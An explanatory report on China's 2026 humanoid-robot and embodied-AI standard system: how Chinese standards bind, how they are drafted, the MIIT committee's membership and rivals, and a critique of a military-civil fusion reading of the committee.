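# China's 2026 standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI

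## How Chinese standards work, and what a standard system is

On 28 February 2026 a technical committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released the Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System (2026 Edition), or the February system. It is a six-part plan of the standards that China needs for human-shaped robots and for the AI that lets machines act in the physical world. More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users took part, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). The February system sets no technical requirements, so a robot cannot pass or fail it. Many outlets mistakenly announced it as China's first national standards for humanoid robots. CGTN's *China releases national standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) uses "national standards"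 in the headline but "national standard system" in the first sentence. The news site TechNode more accurately called it a "framework". China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which are voluntary, came later. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) reported that six came out in October 2026 and take effect on 1 April 2027.

### Kinds of standard and their legal force

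The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in force since January 2018, sets the basic rules. Before this revision of the law, the government wrote most Chinese standards. *Standards and legislation in China*, by SESEC, the European standards office in China, explains that the revision added the market as a second source of standards. As a result, China has a hierarchy of standards that differ greatly in how binding they are.

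| Kind | Code | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard | GB | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding on every product made, sold or imported in China |
| Recommended national standard | GB/T | Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | Voluntary; the state encourages its use |
| Guidance technical document | GB/Z | SAC | Guidance, for technology still in development |
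| Industry standard | Letters for the sector, then /T (SJ/T for electronics) | The ministry in charge of the sector | Voluntary, unless a law, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision provides otherwise |
| Local standard | DB, a regional number, then /T | Provincial governments and some cities | Voluntary |
| Association standard | T/ | Societies, chambers of commerce, industry alliances | Voluntary; members may agree to adopt it |
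| Enterprise standard | Q/ | A company, alone or with others | Binds a company that declares it |

The most important distinction is between mandatory national standards (GB) and all other standards. The government may write a mandatory standard only to protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or to meet what the law calls the basic needs of economic and social management. A company that violates one faces civil liability and an entry in its credit record, and prosecution if the breach amounts to a crime. No recommended, industry, association or enterprise standard may set requirements lower than those of the mandatory standards.

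Both kinds of national standard can come out on the same day, which helps explain the confusion in the press. In October 2026, *涉安全生产、高新技术等领域 一批国家标准发布* (李, 2026) reported a batch of 515 national standards and guidance documents. The batch included a mandatory standard for pressure cookers and, among the high-technology items, the new standards for humanoid robots. Once the pressure cooker standard is in force, no one may sell a cooker in China that fails it, but the robot standards do not themselves bar the sale of a humanoid robot that falls short of them.

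MIIT can propose and draft mandatory national standards, but SAC, which works under the State Administration for Market Regulation, decides whether such a project goes ahead. SAC is also responsible for recommended national standards. By itself, MIIT can issue only industry standards, and only on matters that no recommended national standard covers, under 国家市场监督管理总局's *行业标准管理办法* (2023), the regulator's rules for industry standards. So it makes sense that, as 环球网's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026) reports, on the day of the release the humanoid committee (MIIT/TC8), which MIIT had set up in December 2025, named industry standards as its next task. A different body, the national committee for robot standards, handled the six national standards of October.

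Much of the Chinese work on embodied AI takes the form of guidance documents, which get little press attention. SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* includes a table of related projects, nine of which have a Z in their plan numbers, marking them as guidance documents. They cover topics such as data quality and the trustworthiness of embodied systems. This form suits a technology whose designs have not settled, because manufacturers don't have to retool their factories if the guidance turns out to be wrong.

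### How a recommended standard can still bind

A robot maker can choose whether to adopt a voluntary GB/T standard, but it must meet any standard it claims to follow. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires companies to publish the numbers and names of the standards they follow and to make products that meet them. Under Article 36, a company whose products don't meet the standards it has declared bears civil liability.

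Buyers can also make a recommended standard compulsory in practice. Article 36 of the regulator's general rules for national standards (SESEC's translation, *Administrative Measures for National Standards*, 2022) encourages the use of recommended standards in government procurement, infrastructure and basic public services. If a city writes a GB/T number into a tender for hospital robots, every bidder must meet that standard. A local government can do much the same by subsidizing only models that conform. A company that does not want the contract or the subsidy is still free to ignore the standard, but in a young industry where public bodies are large customers, these conditions could matter more than the standard's formal status.

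The regulator bars ministries from putting licensing, certification or approval requirements into industry standards, so an MIIT industry standard cannot itself require anyone to get a certificate. But a testing body can certify robots against the standard, and customers or insurers can then ask for the certificate.

Citation in law is the route with the widest reach. If a law or a mandatory standard requires a test and names a GB/T document as the method, every company under that rule has to use the method, even if it never adopted the document. This fits the Standardization Law, which states that one purpose of recommended national standards is to complement mandatory ones. Article 22 of the law limits all these routes by prohibiting the use of standards to exclude or restrict competition.

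### From proposal to date of effect

For a recommended national standard the regulator's general rules lay down this path:

1. A company, public body or citizen proposes a standard. If the proposal survives a first assessment, the technical committee for the field sends SAC an application with a draft attached.
2. SAC has specialists assess the project and opens it to public comment, generally for at least 30 days. If it approves, it issues a project plan, and the clock starts.
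3. A working group drafts the text, along with an explanation of where the requirements come from and how they compare with foreign standards.
4. The public gets the draft, generally for at least 60 days.
5. The technical committee reviews the revised draft at a meeting. Where no committee exists, a panel of at least 15 experts does so, and the drafters may not sit on it.
6. SAC has the file checked, approves the standard, gives it a number and publishes it by announcement.
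7. After a transition period the standard takes effect. Until then companies may follow the old standard, if there is one, or the new.

The file should generally reach SAC within 18 months of the project plan, with a possible six-month extension. After publication, the responsible bodies review each standard, generally at least every five years, and keep, revise or repeal it.

The six humanoid standards of October 2026 show how long the process can take. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) announced in April 2025 that the series on technical requirements, which makes up five of the six, had received project approval. The market regulator confirmed publication on 15 October 2026, according to 央视网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The standards take effect on 1 April 2027. The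 series therefore took about a year and a half to go from approval to publication, and companies have five and a half months to prepare. SAC approved the series some ten months before the February 2026 standard system existed, so the series cannot have originated in that system.

The number on a standard's cover shows its type and year of issue. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists one of the six as GB/T 48317.2—2026. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, 48317 is the serial number, 2 is the part, and 2026 is the year of issue.

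Industry standards pass through similar stages inside a ministry. In July 2026, MIIT had a group of planned industry standards at the first stage, including some for humanoid robots in electrical substations and home appliance factories. Science and Technology Daily's *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026) carried the call for comments. The standards were still only planned, so manufacturers had nothing to comply with yet.

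Mandatory standards take longer. *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), 国家市场监督管理总局's rules for mandatory standards, generally gives the drafting ministry two years from the project plan to the final text, and the ministry may ask for up to one more. Approval should then take no more than two months. China must also notify the World Trade Organization of a draft that departs from international standards and would significantly affect other members' trade. Foreign-invested companies have the same right as Chinese-owned ones to take part in the drafting, and the finished standard applies equally to both. The nine mandatory standards that MIIT proposed in December 2026 are at the start of this process, and on an ordinary schedule the last might not be in force before 2029.

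### "Shall" and "should"

The drafting rules for China's national, industry and local standards are themselves a standard, *标准化工作导则* (2020), or GB/T 1.1-2020. Chinese standards usually distinguish requirements from recommendations with one character, 应 (*yīng*) for a requirement and 宜 (*yí*) for a recommendation. These match "shall" and "should" in international standards. The Linux Foundation's *Definitions* reproduces wording from the international drafting directives, in which "shall" means "is required to" and "should" means "it is recommended that".

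The October standard on motion control contains both requirements and recommendations. The robot's computer *shall* calculate the movement of the whole body at least once every 20 milliseconds, and the control loop in each joint *should* run at least once every millisecond. A robot with a 25-millisecond body cycle does not conform, but a 2-millisecond joint loop is allowed because the joint-loop figure is only a recommendation.

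Whether a company must meet a number in a Chinese standard depends on whether the document binds the company and whether the sentence containing the number is a requirement. The 20-millisecond limit is a requirement in a voluntary document. In mandatory national standards, this distinction mostly disappears, because the regulator's rules since 2020 make every technical requirement compulsory and require that each be verifiable.

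Press reports often blur the difference between a recommendation and a requirement. The figures above come from 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview in the Beijing Daily with a standards manager at the centre that led the drafting on motion control. The article first reports, with 宜, that a robot should be able to move loads of 15 kilograms or more, but later says robots must reach that figure. It also describes 0.5 metres per second as the suggested top speed near people and, in the next sentence, as a safety red line. To know whether such a figure is recommended or required, a reader needs to check which character the standard itself uses.

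### What a standard system does

A standard system (标准体系) lists a field's existing standards, those being drafted and those still needed, grouped by how they relate to one another. Yin Chengxin, of the humanoid committee's secretariat, similarly described the February system to the reporter 杨 (2026) as a top-level framework for the standards that would follow.

The earlier model is a guide to AI standards that MIIT issued in June 2024 with the cyberspace regulator, the state planning commission and SAC. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025). The four bodies aimed for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying the standards, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards.

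Most of the guide classifies standards into seven parts, from basic matters such as terminology, through data, chips and key technologies, to products, industrial uses and safety. Each part is divided into topics, and the guide briefly describes the standards each topic needs. Under smart chips, for example, it calls for standards on instruction sets and programming interfaces but does not specify an instruction set. A chip designer could learn from it which standards are planned, but not what they will require.

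A standard system can influence which national standards are approved. When SAC's reviewers assess a proposal, they must examine, among other things, the existing system of standards in the field. A proposal that fills a marked gap is therefore easier to justify than one that duplicates another standard. This is useful when committees' responsibilities overlap, as they do here. The humanoid committee, the national robot committee and the national AI subcommittee are all working on robots that learn. Publishing the system also lets companies see where to send their engineers.

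A standard system cannot guarantee that the standards will appear. One of the nine guidance projects in SESEC's table, on grading the intelligence of embodied systems, is marked "canceled". The humanoid committee published a first list of 52 planned standards alongside the February system.

### Humanoid robots and embodied AI

The February system covers humanoid robots and embodied AI, which overlap only partly. MIIT defined humanoid robots in August 2026, in its draft guide to a national standard system for them. It described a humanoid robot as a new kind of intelligent device, driven by AI, with human-like form and abilities, that can carry out complex tasks on its own, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The definition does not mention legs, and the Chinese industry counts wheeled machines with a human-like upper body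 as humanoid robots. But the definition does require autonomy, so read strictly, it would exclude a human-shaped machine that only replays a recorded dance or that a person controls remotely.

Embodied AI (具身智能, which Chinese sources translate as "embodied intelligence") is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. The machine can have any shape, such as a robot dog, a factory arm or a delivery cart. The 2024 guide put embodied AI and robots on separate branches, with embodied AI as one of twelve key technologies and intelligent robots among the products. Under embodied AI, the guide listed topics such as navigation, simulation and behaviour learning, which apply to machines of any shape.

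The humanoid committee joined the branches. Its secretary-general, Liang Liang, told the Global Times reporter 陈 in *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉* that humanoid robots are the typical flagship product of embodied AI and its best carrier. "Typical" fairly describes where Chinese companies have put their effort, but "best" is the industry's opinion of its own product. For some work, such as inspections at a power company, robots that run on tracks might be a better choice.

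The choice affects who has to read the standards. A standard on training data for embodied AI concerns makers of robot dogs as much as makers of humanoids, but a standard on two-legged walking doesn't concern robot dog makers. Of the two documents, MIIT's August draft has the narrower title, which mentions humanoid robots but not embodied AI.

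## Humanoid robots in China before the standards, 2023 to 2025

China's humanoid robot industry developed on a government timetable. In early November 2023 MIIT published *人形机器人创新发展指导意见* (2023), its guiding opinions on humanoid robots, which set goals for 2025 and 2027. The ministry thought humanoids might become the next disruptive product after the computer, the smartphone and the electric car.

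For 2025, MIIT wanted breakthroughs in what the industry calls the robot's brain (the models that understand and plan), its cerebellum (the models that control movement) and its limbs, along with a secure supply of core parts. It wanted complete machines to reach an advanced international level and enter batch production, with trial uses in hazardous work, factories and public services. It also hoped for two or three companies with global influence and two or three industrial clusters. By 2027, it wanted a reliable supply chain, large-scale production and robots at work throughout the real economy, with China's overall strength in the field at the world's advanced level.

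None of these goals specified a number of robots. Dang, in the South China Morning Post, translated the 2025 production goal as "mass production", but the Chinese term, 批量生产, can also mean batch production, so a few hundred robots a year could arguably have met it. MIIT also called for measurable test benchmarks and a standard system for humanoid robots. The standard system came out more than two years later, in February 2026.

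Around the same time, a group of companies founded the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which later drafted many of the standards. The founders make complete robots, core components and large AI models, and they wanted the centre to develop hardware and software platforms for others to build on, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023).

### The first year of mass production

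On 21 January 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at MIIT, said that China had more than 140 makers of complete humanoid robots in 2025 and that they had released more than 330 models. Many later reports repeat these figures. In remarks printed in China Electronics News' *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026), he also said that the industry generally regarded 2025 as the first year of mass production. It is unclear whether all of these models came out that year. Gasgoo's *MIIT Clarifies Next Key Priorities for Humanoid Robots* treats the number as a running total, but Zhang's sentence in Chinese could refer to 2025 alone.

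Estimates of how many robots these companies made differ widely. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, puts Chinese production in 2025 at 12,800, about 90% of the world total. China Electronics News (2026) counted about 14,400 Chinese shipments. *2026人形机器人产业展望* (Ren, Zheng and Zhou, 2026) cites a research institute that expected about 18,000, a rise of more than 650% on 2024. That is more than the roughly 13,000 that China Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* gives for the whole world. Even the highest estimate is far below China's output of industrial robots, which MERICS puts at 556,000 a year.

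The China Electronics News figures for the nine largest of the 140 makers add up to about 14,300 robots, nearly the whole national total. If those figures are roughly right, most Chinese humanoid companies had a robot to show in 2025 but had shipped hardly any.

### Parts and data that did not fit together

A program that moves a robot's arm sends each joint a stream of commands, such as an angle to reach or a force to apply. If two makers' joints take different commands, or the same commands in different formats, an engineer has to rewrite a program written for one robot before it will run on the other. In 2025 the Shanghai AI industry association proposed an interface standard to deal with this. In its drafting note, the association describes the lack of standard motion-control interfaces as a main bottleneck for embodied AI in humanoid robots.

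Hands and other parts raise the same difficulty. A robot maker that changes its supplier of dexterous hands may also have to change the wrist mounting, wiring and control software. Suppliers can end up making small runs of a part for each customer. MIIT's 2024 plan for a humanoid standards committee put interfaces for core parts among the standards to write first. In China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026), Liang Liang and Jiang Lei, two leaders of the resulting committee, hoped that common specifications would cut the cost of adapting parts to one another, let suppliers produce general-purpose components in volume, and stop companies from repeating the same basic research.

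Data is a harder problem. Robots learn many tasks from recordings of robots doing them. A recording of a robot picking up a cup might contain camera images, joint angles and force readings, and the joint angles make sense only for a body with those joints. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026), by people drafting an international standard for humanoid datasets, argues that a useful dataset has to preserve the relationship between the robot's body, the action, the task and the scene. Companies that record these differently, or omit some of them, can't easily pool their data. In 2025 China announced its first dataset standards for humanoids, which set common rules for collecting, labelling and storing data, according to Chinascope's *China Aims for Global Leadership with New Humanoid Robot Data Standards*. With a shared format, a second company can see exactly what the first robot's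 fingers did, but if its own robot's hand has fewer fingers, it still has to work out how that hand should do the same thing.

### Figures that nobody could compare

Unitree and UBTech, two of the best-known Chinese makers, can both claim to have led the world in humanoid robots in 2025. Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500, not counting wheeled ones, according to *Unitree Leads Humanoid Robot Race*, a post on a software vendor's blog. UBTech reported 1,079 sales and also came first, because it counted only "full-size" robots. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) defines these as robots taller than 160 centimetres that are neither toys nor remote-controlled.

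Comparing the two companies' sales of the same kind of robot would require a breakdown of Unitree's total by height and by how customers control the robots, and a count of UBTech's smaller models. A third company, AgiBot, came first in a ranking by the market research firm Omdia, according to China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). AgiBot itself counts "general-purpose embodied robots", a label that does not specify legs or even a human shape. It had made 5,000 of them by early December 2025, according to Shi's *Embodied intelligence industry shows big leap forward in 2025* (2026).

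Technical figures can mislead buyers even more. Makers of dexterous hands advertise degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a hand can move. In August 2026, hands on the Chinese market had from 6 to 42, and the makers that China Electronics News (2026) interviewed all agreed that a higher number does not make a hand more dexterous. One said the human hand has 22 and a robot needs about 20. Another warned that extra joints make a hand harder to control and can lower its success rate at real tasks.

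Success rates are also hard to compare between laboratories. Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* points out that two laboratories may not mean the same thing by "grasp" or "success". If one counts a cup as grasped once it leaves the table, and the other only once it stands on a shelf, the first could report 95% and the second 80%, even though the second might have the better robot.

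No finished test standard for humanoid robots existed outside China either, so Chinese regulators had none to copy. According to NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal that the US standards agency published in April 2026, the last rigorous comparison of humanoid robots was the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US defence contest whose tests NIST designed in 2013 and 2014. In 2026, the test method for legged robots' walking from ISO, the international standards body, was still a final draft.

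### Stage shows and useful work

Most people in China knew humanoid robots as performers. Sixteen appeared at the televised Spring Festival gala in early 2025, and others ran marathons and boxed later in the year. The Hangzhou government's *Yearender* (2026) recounts that some developers gave public demonstrations to prove that there was no human inside their robots. Organizers planned 19 events for the World Humanoid Robot Games that August, 11 of them athletic competitions, according to the Beijing government's *World Humanoid Robot Games Are Coming!* (2025).

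A dance is weak evidence that a robot can work in a factory, because the developers know the stage, the music and every step beforehand. MERICS calls such demonstrations misleading because the robots rarely act on their own in real time. Instead, people usually program the movements in advance or control the robots remotely. UBTech's founder has said that in factories, humanoids are only half as efficient as people.

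The shows had some engineering value. Unitree's marketing manager said at the World Robot Conference in August 2025 that boxing forces a robot to coordinate many joints quickly and recover its balance after a blow. But Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, told the same conference that the hardware was generally good enough and that the AI fell far short of what industry needed. Xinhua's *China poised for further humanoid robot innovation, commercialization* (2025) also describes a demonstration more relevant to that problem, in which a robot from Galaxea AI made a bed in an untidy room after a spoken request. A hotel could not base an order on that one demonstration, because it does not establish how often the robot would succeed.

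### The first national standard projects, April 2025

Buyers also had no agreed way to decide whether to accept a robot they had ordered. Pang Jianxin, a vice-president of UBTech, told Science and Technology Daily in April 2025 that robots could already carry loads, pick up small objects and do housework, but that there were no unified requirements for such tasks and no technical standards for acceptance or supervision.

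The occasion was SAC's approval of China's first national standard projects for humanoid robots. The announcements named four subjects, which roughly follow the steps of a robot's work:

- environmental perception
- decision-making and planning
- motion control
- task execution, including dexterous handling, two-armed work and work that involves moving on legs

A Beijing automation institute, which runs the secretariat of the national robot committee, coordinated the projects. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led the drafting on motion control and co-led the other three subjects, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. UBTech led the drafting on task execution. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was among the other organizations that proposed the series.

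The Beijing centre also develops a robot, Tiangong, and a software platform, Huisi Kaiwu, so it was helping to write requirements for products like its own. This is normal in standards work, because most people who understand a technology work for the organizations that make it. But it gives drafters a reason to prefer figures that their own robots already reach, which is one reason the public comment periods matter. The centre differs a little from an ordinary company because MIIT backed Tiangong as an open-source base model that other makers could build on.

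Other bodies moved faster than SAC. Around January 2025, a Shanghai innovation centre and its partners released one guideline for classifying uses of humanoid robots and another for grading embodied intelligence. Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025) calls them national standards, though SAC had not yet issued any for humanoids. In May, the Chinese Institute of Electronics released a standard for grading humanoid intelligence, also led by the Beijing centre, with four dimensions and five levels. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) describes it as the world's first. Robot makers could then choose whichever grading scheme, Shanghai's or Beijing's, suited their product.

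### The planners' warning, November 2025

On 27 November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner, warned that the industry was getting crowded. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies and that the number was still rising. More than half were start-ups or had come from other lines of business. The embodied AI industry was growing by more than 50%.

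In remarks carried by 环球网, Li called the newcomers good for innovation but said that China must guard against "重复度高的产品“扎堆”上市" (highly repetitive products crowding onto the market) and against a squeeze on research and development. In English, Zhang and Woo of Reuters wrote of "highly repetitive products", and Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025) described "a glut of homogeneous products". Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) called the warning a rare official expression of concern. Li used the word "bubble" only to say that every frontier industry has to balance speed against bubbles.

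The NDRC's figure of 150 companies is higher than the 140 that MIIT gave two months later, most likely because MIIT counted only makers of complete robots. According to MERICS, the 150 include companies that focus on software or components.

Li's first remedy was to speed up work on industry standards and evaluation systems and to set rules for companies entering and leaving the sector. Standards might not reduce the number of companies. Common interfaces could make it easier for a newcomer to buy joints and hands off the shelf and assemble another similar robot. Common tests would tend to reduce the number, because a maker whose robot scores badly will struggle to win orders. A rule that actually restricted entry would need a mandatory standard or some form of licensing. MERICS nevertheless suggests that the standards committee MIIT set up the following month "may precipitate a cull".

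## The ministry's standards committee, December 2025

On 24 November 2025, three days before the NDRC's warning, MIIT proposed 65 members for a new standards committee on humanoid robots. The ministry's notice, as 环球网 reported it, described a committee of MIIT itself, which would draft industry standards, although TechNode reported that the committee would oversee national standards. By the founding meeting in Beijing on 26 December, the list had grown to 76 members and the committee had added embodied intelligence to its name. The members approved a charter, rules for the secretariat and a procedure for drafting standards, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Industrial and Information Technology Ministry's Committee on Standardization* (2025).

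The chairman is Xie Shaofeng, then MIIT's chief engineer. By July 2026 the China Science Daily described him as head of the OpenAtom Foundation, which supports open-source software. Two of the five vice-chairmen, Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, are founders of leading robot companies. Two more, Xiong Youjun and Jiang Lei, run the state-backed innovation centres in Beijing and Shanghai. The fifth, Liang Liang, is also secretary-general. He comes from the Chinese Institute of Electronics, an association directly under MIIT that provides the committee's secretariat.

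The committee started with six working groups, which SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists as general matters, limbs and components, brain-inspired and intelligent computing, complete machines and systems, applications, and safety. The committee added a seventh, on data, in July 2026.

### Who has a seat

SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* gives every member's employer. Sorted by type, the 76 seats divide like this:

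| Employer | Seats | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies other than innovation centres | 35 | Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech, Huawei, Haier |
| Companies that run regional innovation centres | 5 | Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Hubei, Chengdu |
| Universities | 14 | Tsinghua, Beihang, Harbin Institute of Technology |
| MIIT, its institutes and the Chinese Institute of Electronics | 12 | China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) |
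| Other research institutes | 10 | Three institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |

Companies therefore hold 40 seats, or 53%. That count includes five state-backed innovation centres, and without them industry's share falls to 46%, short of a majority. All the companies are Chinese-owned, so foreign robot makers have no seats.

Roughly 20 of the seats belong to companies that mainly make robots or the AI that runs them. Most of China's about 140 makers of complete humanoids therefore have no seat. No hospital, care home, insurer, consumer group or trade union has one either.

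### What the committee can decide

The committee drafts and revises industry standards, and MIIT approves and publishes them. On 16 November 2026, MIIT approved and published five standards from the committee, covering joints, dexterous hands, training grounds, training data and grades of intelligence, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026).

The committee only loosely followed its original plan. When the committee was founded, the Securities Times reported that it would start with multimodal perception (combining cameras, touch and other senses), data collection, general requirements for complete machines, and general safety rules. Of the five November standards, only the one on training data clearly matches that list.

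The committee can also do preparatory work on national standards, which only SAC can approve. Yin Chengxin of the secretariat told 杨 in August 2026 that the committee had begun research on several mandatory national standards. In December MIIT's science and technology department invited comments on nine such projects in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026).

Yin also spoke of building an accident database and a market access system based on built-in safety, though the committee has no power to keep a robot off the market.

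### Rival committees

Other committees had already begun to cover the humanoid committee's field. The national AI subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42, had 62 expert members and 602 company members by July 2025. Its working group on embodied AI was already discussing drafts on systems, data, large models and intelligence grading, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Most of these drafts were at an early stage, and the experts still disagreed about basics such as scope and definitions.

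MIIT had also set up an AI committee, MIIT/TC1, at the end of 2024. Within a year it had more than 800 member organisations, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. Its projects included a method for testing embodied AI. This took effect as an industry standard on 1 June 2026, more than five months before the humanoid committee's five standards did.

The projects overlap in several places:

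| Subject | Humanoid committee | SC42 and its parent, TC28 | MIIT's AI committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of intelligence | Published November 2026 | Project cancelled | – |
| Training grounds | Published November 2026 | Guidelines in drafting | – |
| Training data | Management rules published November 2026 | Data quality specification in drafting | – |
| Performance tests | Tests for joints and hands, published November 2026 | General test methods under discussion in June 2026 | Benchmark method in force June 2026 |

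SESEC "speculates" that the humanoid committee will complicate a competition that MIIT's AI committee had already started with SC42. Part of the reason is that different institutes run the committees. CESI provides SC42's secretariat, while the secretary-general of MIIT's AI committee, Wei Kai, heads the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Both institutes also test robots. CESI has released a benchmark called EIbench, and CAICT has one called EAI Bench. Six companies completed the first round of EAI Bench, which covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body. A robot maker that scores well on one benchmark might have to repeat the testing if a customer asks for the other.

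The rivalry will probably stay limited. Sun Chuanxing of CESI is a deputy secretary-general of the humanoid committee and its main link to SC42's embodied AI group. Other CESI experts co-chair the committee's working group on brain-inspired and intelligent computing, as SESEC reports, and Wei Kai has a seat on the full committee. CESI has also promised to coordinate its work with the committee's. MIIT administers TC28 and guides it jointly with SAC, according to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026). The ministry is thus involved on both sides, and the competition is probably more between institutes that want the work than between MIIT and the market regulator.

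Even so, the duplication has grown. By June 2026, TC28 had a new working group on embodied intelligence, with projects on simulation platforms, operating systems, training systems and performance tests. More than 90 people attended its session. A company that wants a say in all these standards has to send engineers to several committees.

The order in which the committees finish could also matter, because MIIT cannot issue an industry standard on a subject once a national committee has published a GB/T standard on it. Most of SC42's embodied AI projects are guidance documents, which do not appear to block industry standards in this way.

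### The case for letting companies write the rules

Yin told Yang that humanoid technology now changes by the month and sometimes by the week. Officials alone would struggle to write useful standards for a product that changes this fast, so the committee wants companies to work on standards while they build prototypes and train models, so that the rules reflect what engineers have just learned. According to Yin, companies adopt a standard because it solves a real problem, they can carry it out, and it saves them money. The people who will have to use a standard are the most likely to notice if a draft fails on one of these counts.

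Customers on the committee also provide a check on the makers, who would like tests that their robots can pass. Customers need tests that predict whether a robot will do the job. China Southern Power Grid has a seat, and in June 2026 MIIT proposed a standard for humanoids in electrical substations. Wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points there, according to Xinhua, and the lack of a standard was holding back the use of humanoids. Haier and Hisense, which make appliances and also have seats, have an obvious interest in another June proposal, on how to evaluate humanoids' work in appliance factories.

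The October national standards went through another committee, but their drafters worked in a similar way. E Lei of the Beijing innovation centre told the Beijing Daily that the drafters had settled the figures through repeated discussions with leading companies, start-ups and users, and meant them as minimums.

This argument is strongest for factories and substations, where the customer is a large company with its own engineers, and much weaker for homes. The mandatory ethics standard that MIIT proposed in December is aimed at settings such as homes, nurseries and elderly care, but nobody on the committee represents the people who would live with the robots. Another risk is that established makers will favour interfaces that suit their own products. Unitree and AgiBot each hold a vice-chairmanship, while most of their smaller competitors can only comment from outside.

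### The military-civil fusion argument

The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank in Washington, published a much darker interpretation of the same list. In *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, Cheung (2025) argued that the committee is an instrument of military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. Cheung wrote on 18 December, before the founding meeting, and used the 65-name list. Everyone named in the article remained on the final list of 76.

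Cheung's evidence is mostly about employers:

- Fan Chang comes from the 43rd Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. The institute has supported military aerospace programmes.
- Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the Nanjing University of Science and Technology belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with deep ties to military research. A fourth university, in Chengdu, has worked on military drones.
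- Zhu Hao works at an MIIT institute that promotes Chinese cryptography in industry, and Li Wei at a centre for industrial information security.
- SenseTime, Huawei, ZTE and China Mobile are, by Cheung's account, all subject to US restrictions or blacklists.

Cheung infers from this that military needs will shape the standards and make humanoid robots "dual-use by design". Robots that can clear rubble or work with poor communications after an earthquake could also carry supplies for an army in a city. The state-backed innovation centres can quickly turn a standard into test regimes, procurement rules and large pilot projects. Perhaps the most persuasive part of the argument is that if civilian companies build robots in large numbers from interchangeable parts, the armed forces can draw on the same factories in a crisis, even if the standards contain no secret military clause.

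The links to defence research are real, and Cheung could also have cited the Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, which is on the final list. But these universities are also among China's main centres of civilian robotics, so a committee with no military purpose would probably have invited them too. The members whom Cheung singles out for defence, security or sanctions links, including one from a disaster research institute, hold 12 of the 76 seats, and none of them is a chairman, vice-chairman or deputy secretary-general. Cheung offers no evidence of what any of them has asked for in a draft.

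Cheung also calls the body a "national" committee, which makes its powers sound wider than they are. The article places the disaster research institute under the paramilitary People's Armed Police, but the institute belongs to the civilian Ministry of Emergency Management. Cheung treats the committee's size as unusual, but MIIT had set up an 80-member committee on pilot-scale manufacturing earlier in 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has decided to establish* (2025).

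### Cheung's predictions against the standards since

Cheung suggested that the standards might include military requirements for electromagnetic resilience and secure communications. Published descriptions of the five industry standards mention neither as a military need. For dexterous hands, 中金在线 lists uses in manufacturing, household service, medical assistance, education and research. The October national standards specify a top walking speed of at least 1 metre per second, unloaded and on flat ground, which is slow for military use.

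This is only weak evidence against Cheung, however, because China's armed forces have their own system of standards and would not need to put their requirements in a civilian one. A rule on electromagnetic resilience would not prove Cheung right either, since a robot in a substation needs such resilience too.

Cheung was largely right to predict that the state would govern robots centrally throughout their lives. In June 2026, the committee led the launch of a platform that covers robots from development to recycling and gives each one a unique identity, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). The proposed ethics standard would require an unalterable code.

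The motive is harder to establish. Yu Xiuming of CESI gave the Economic Information Daily civilian reasons: batteries can catch fire, limbs can hit people, and the companies involved can blame one another after an accident. A register helps with recalls and liability whatever else the state does with it. Cheung also expected central management of software vulnerabilities and security audits, which the published descriptions do not mention.

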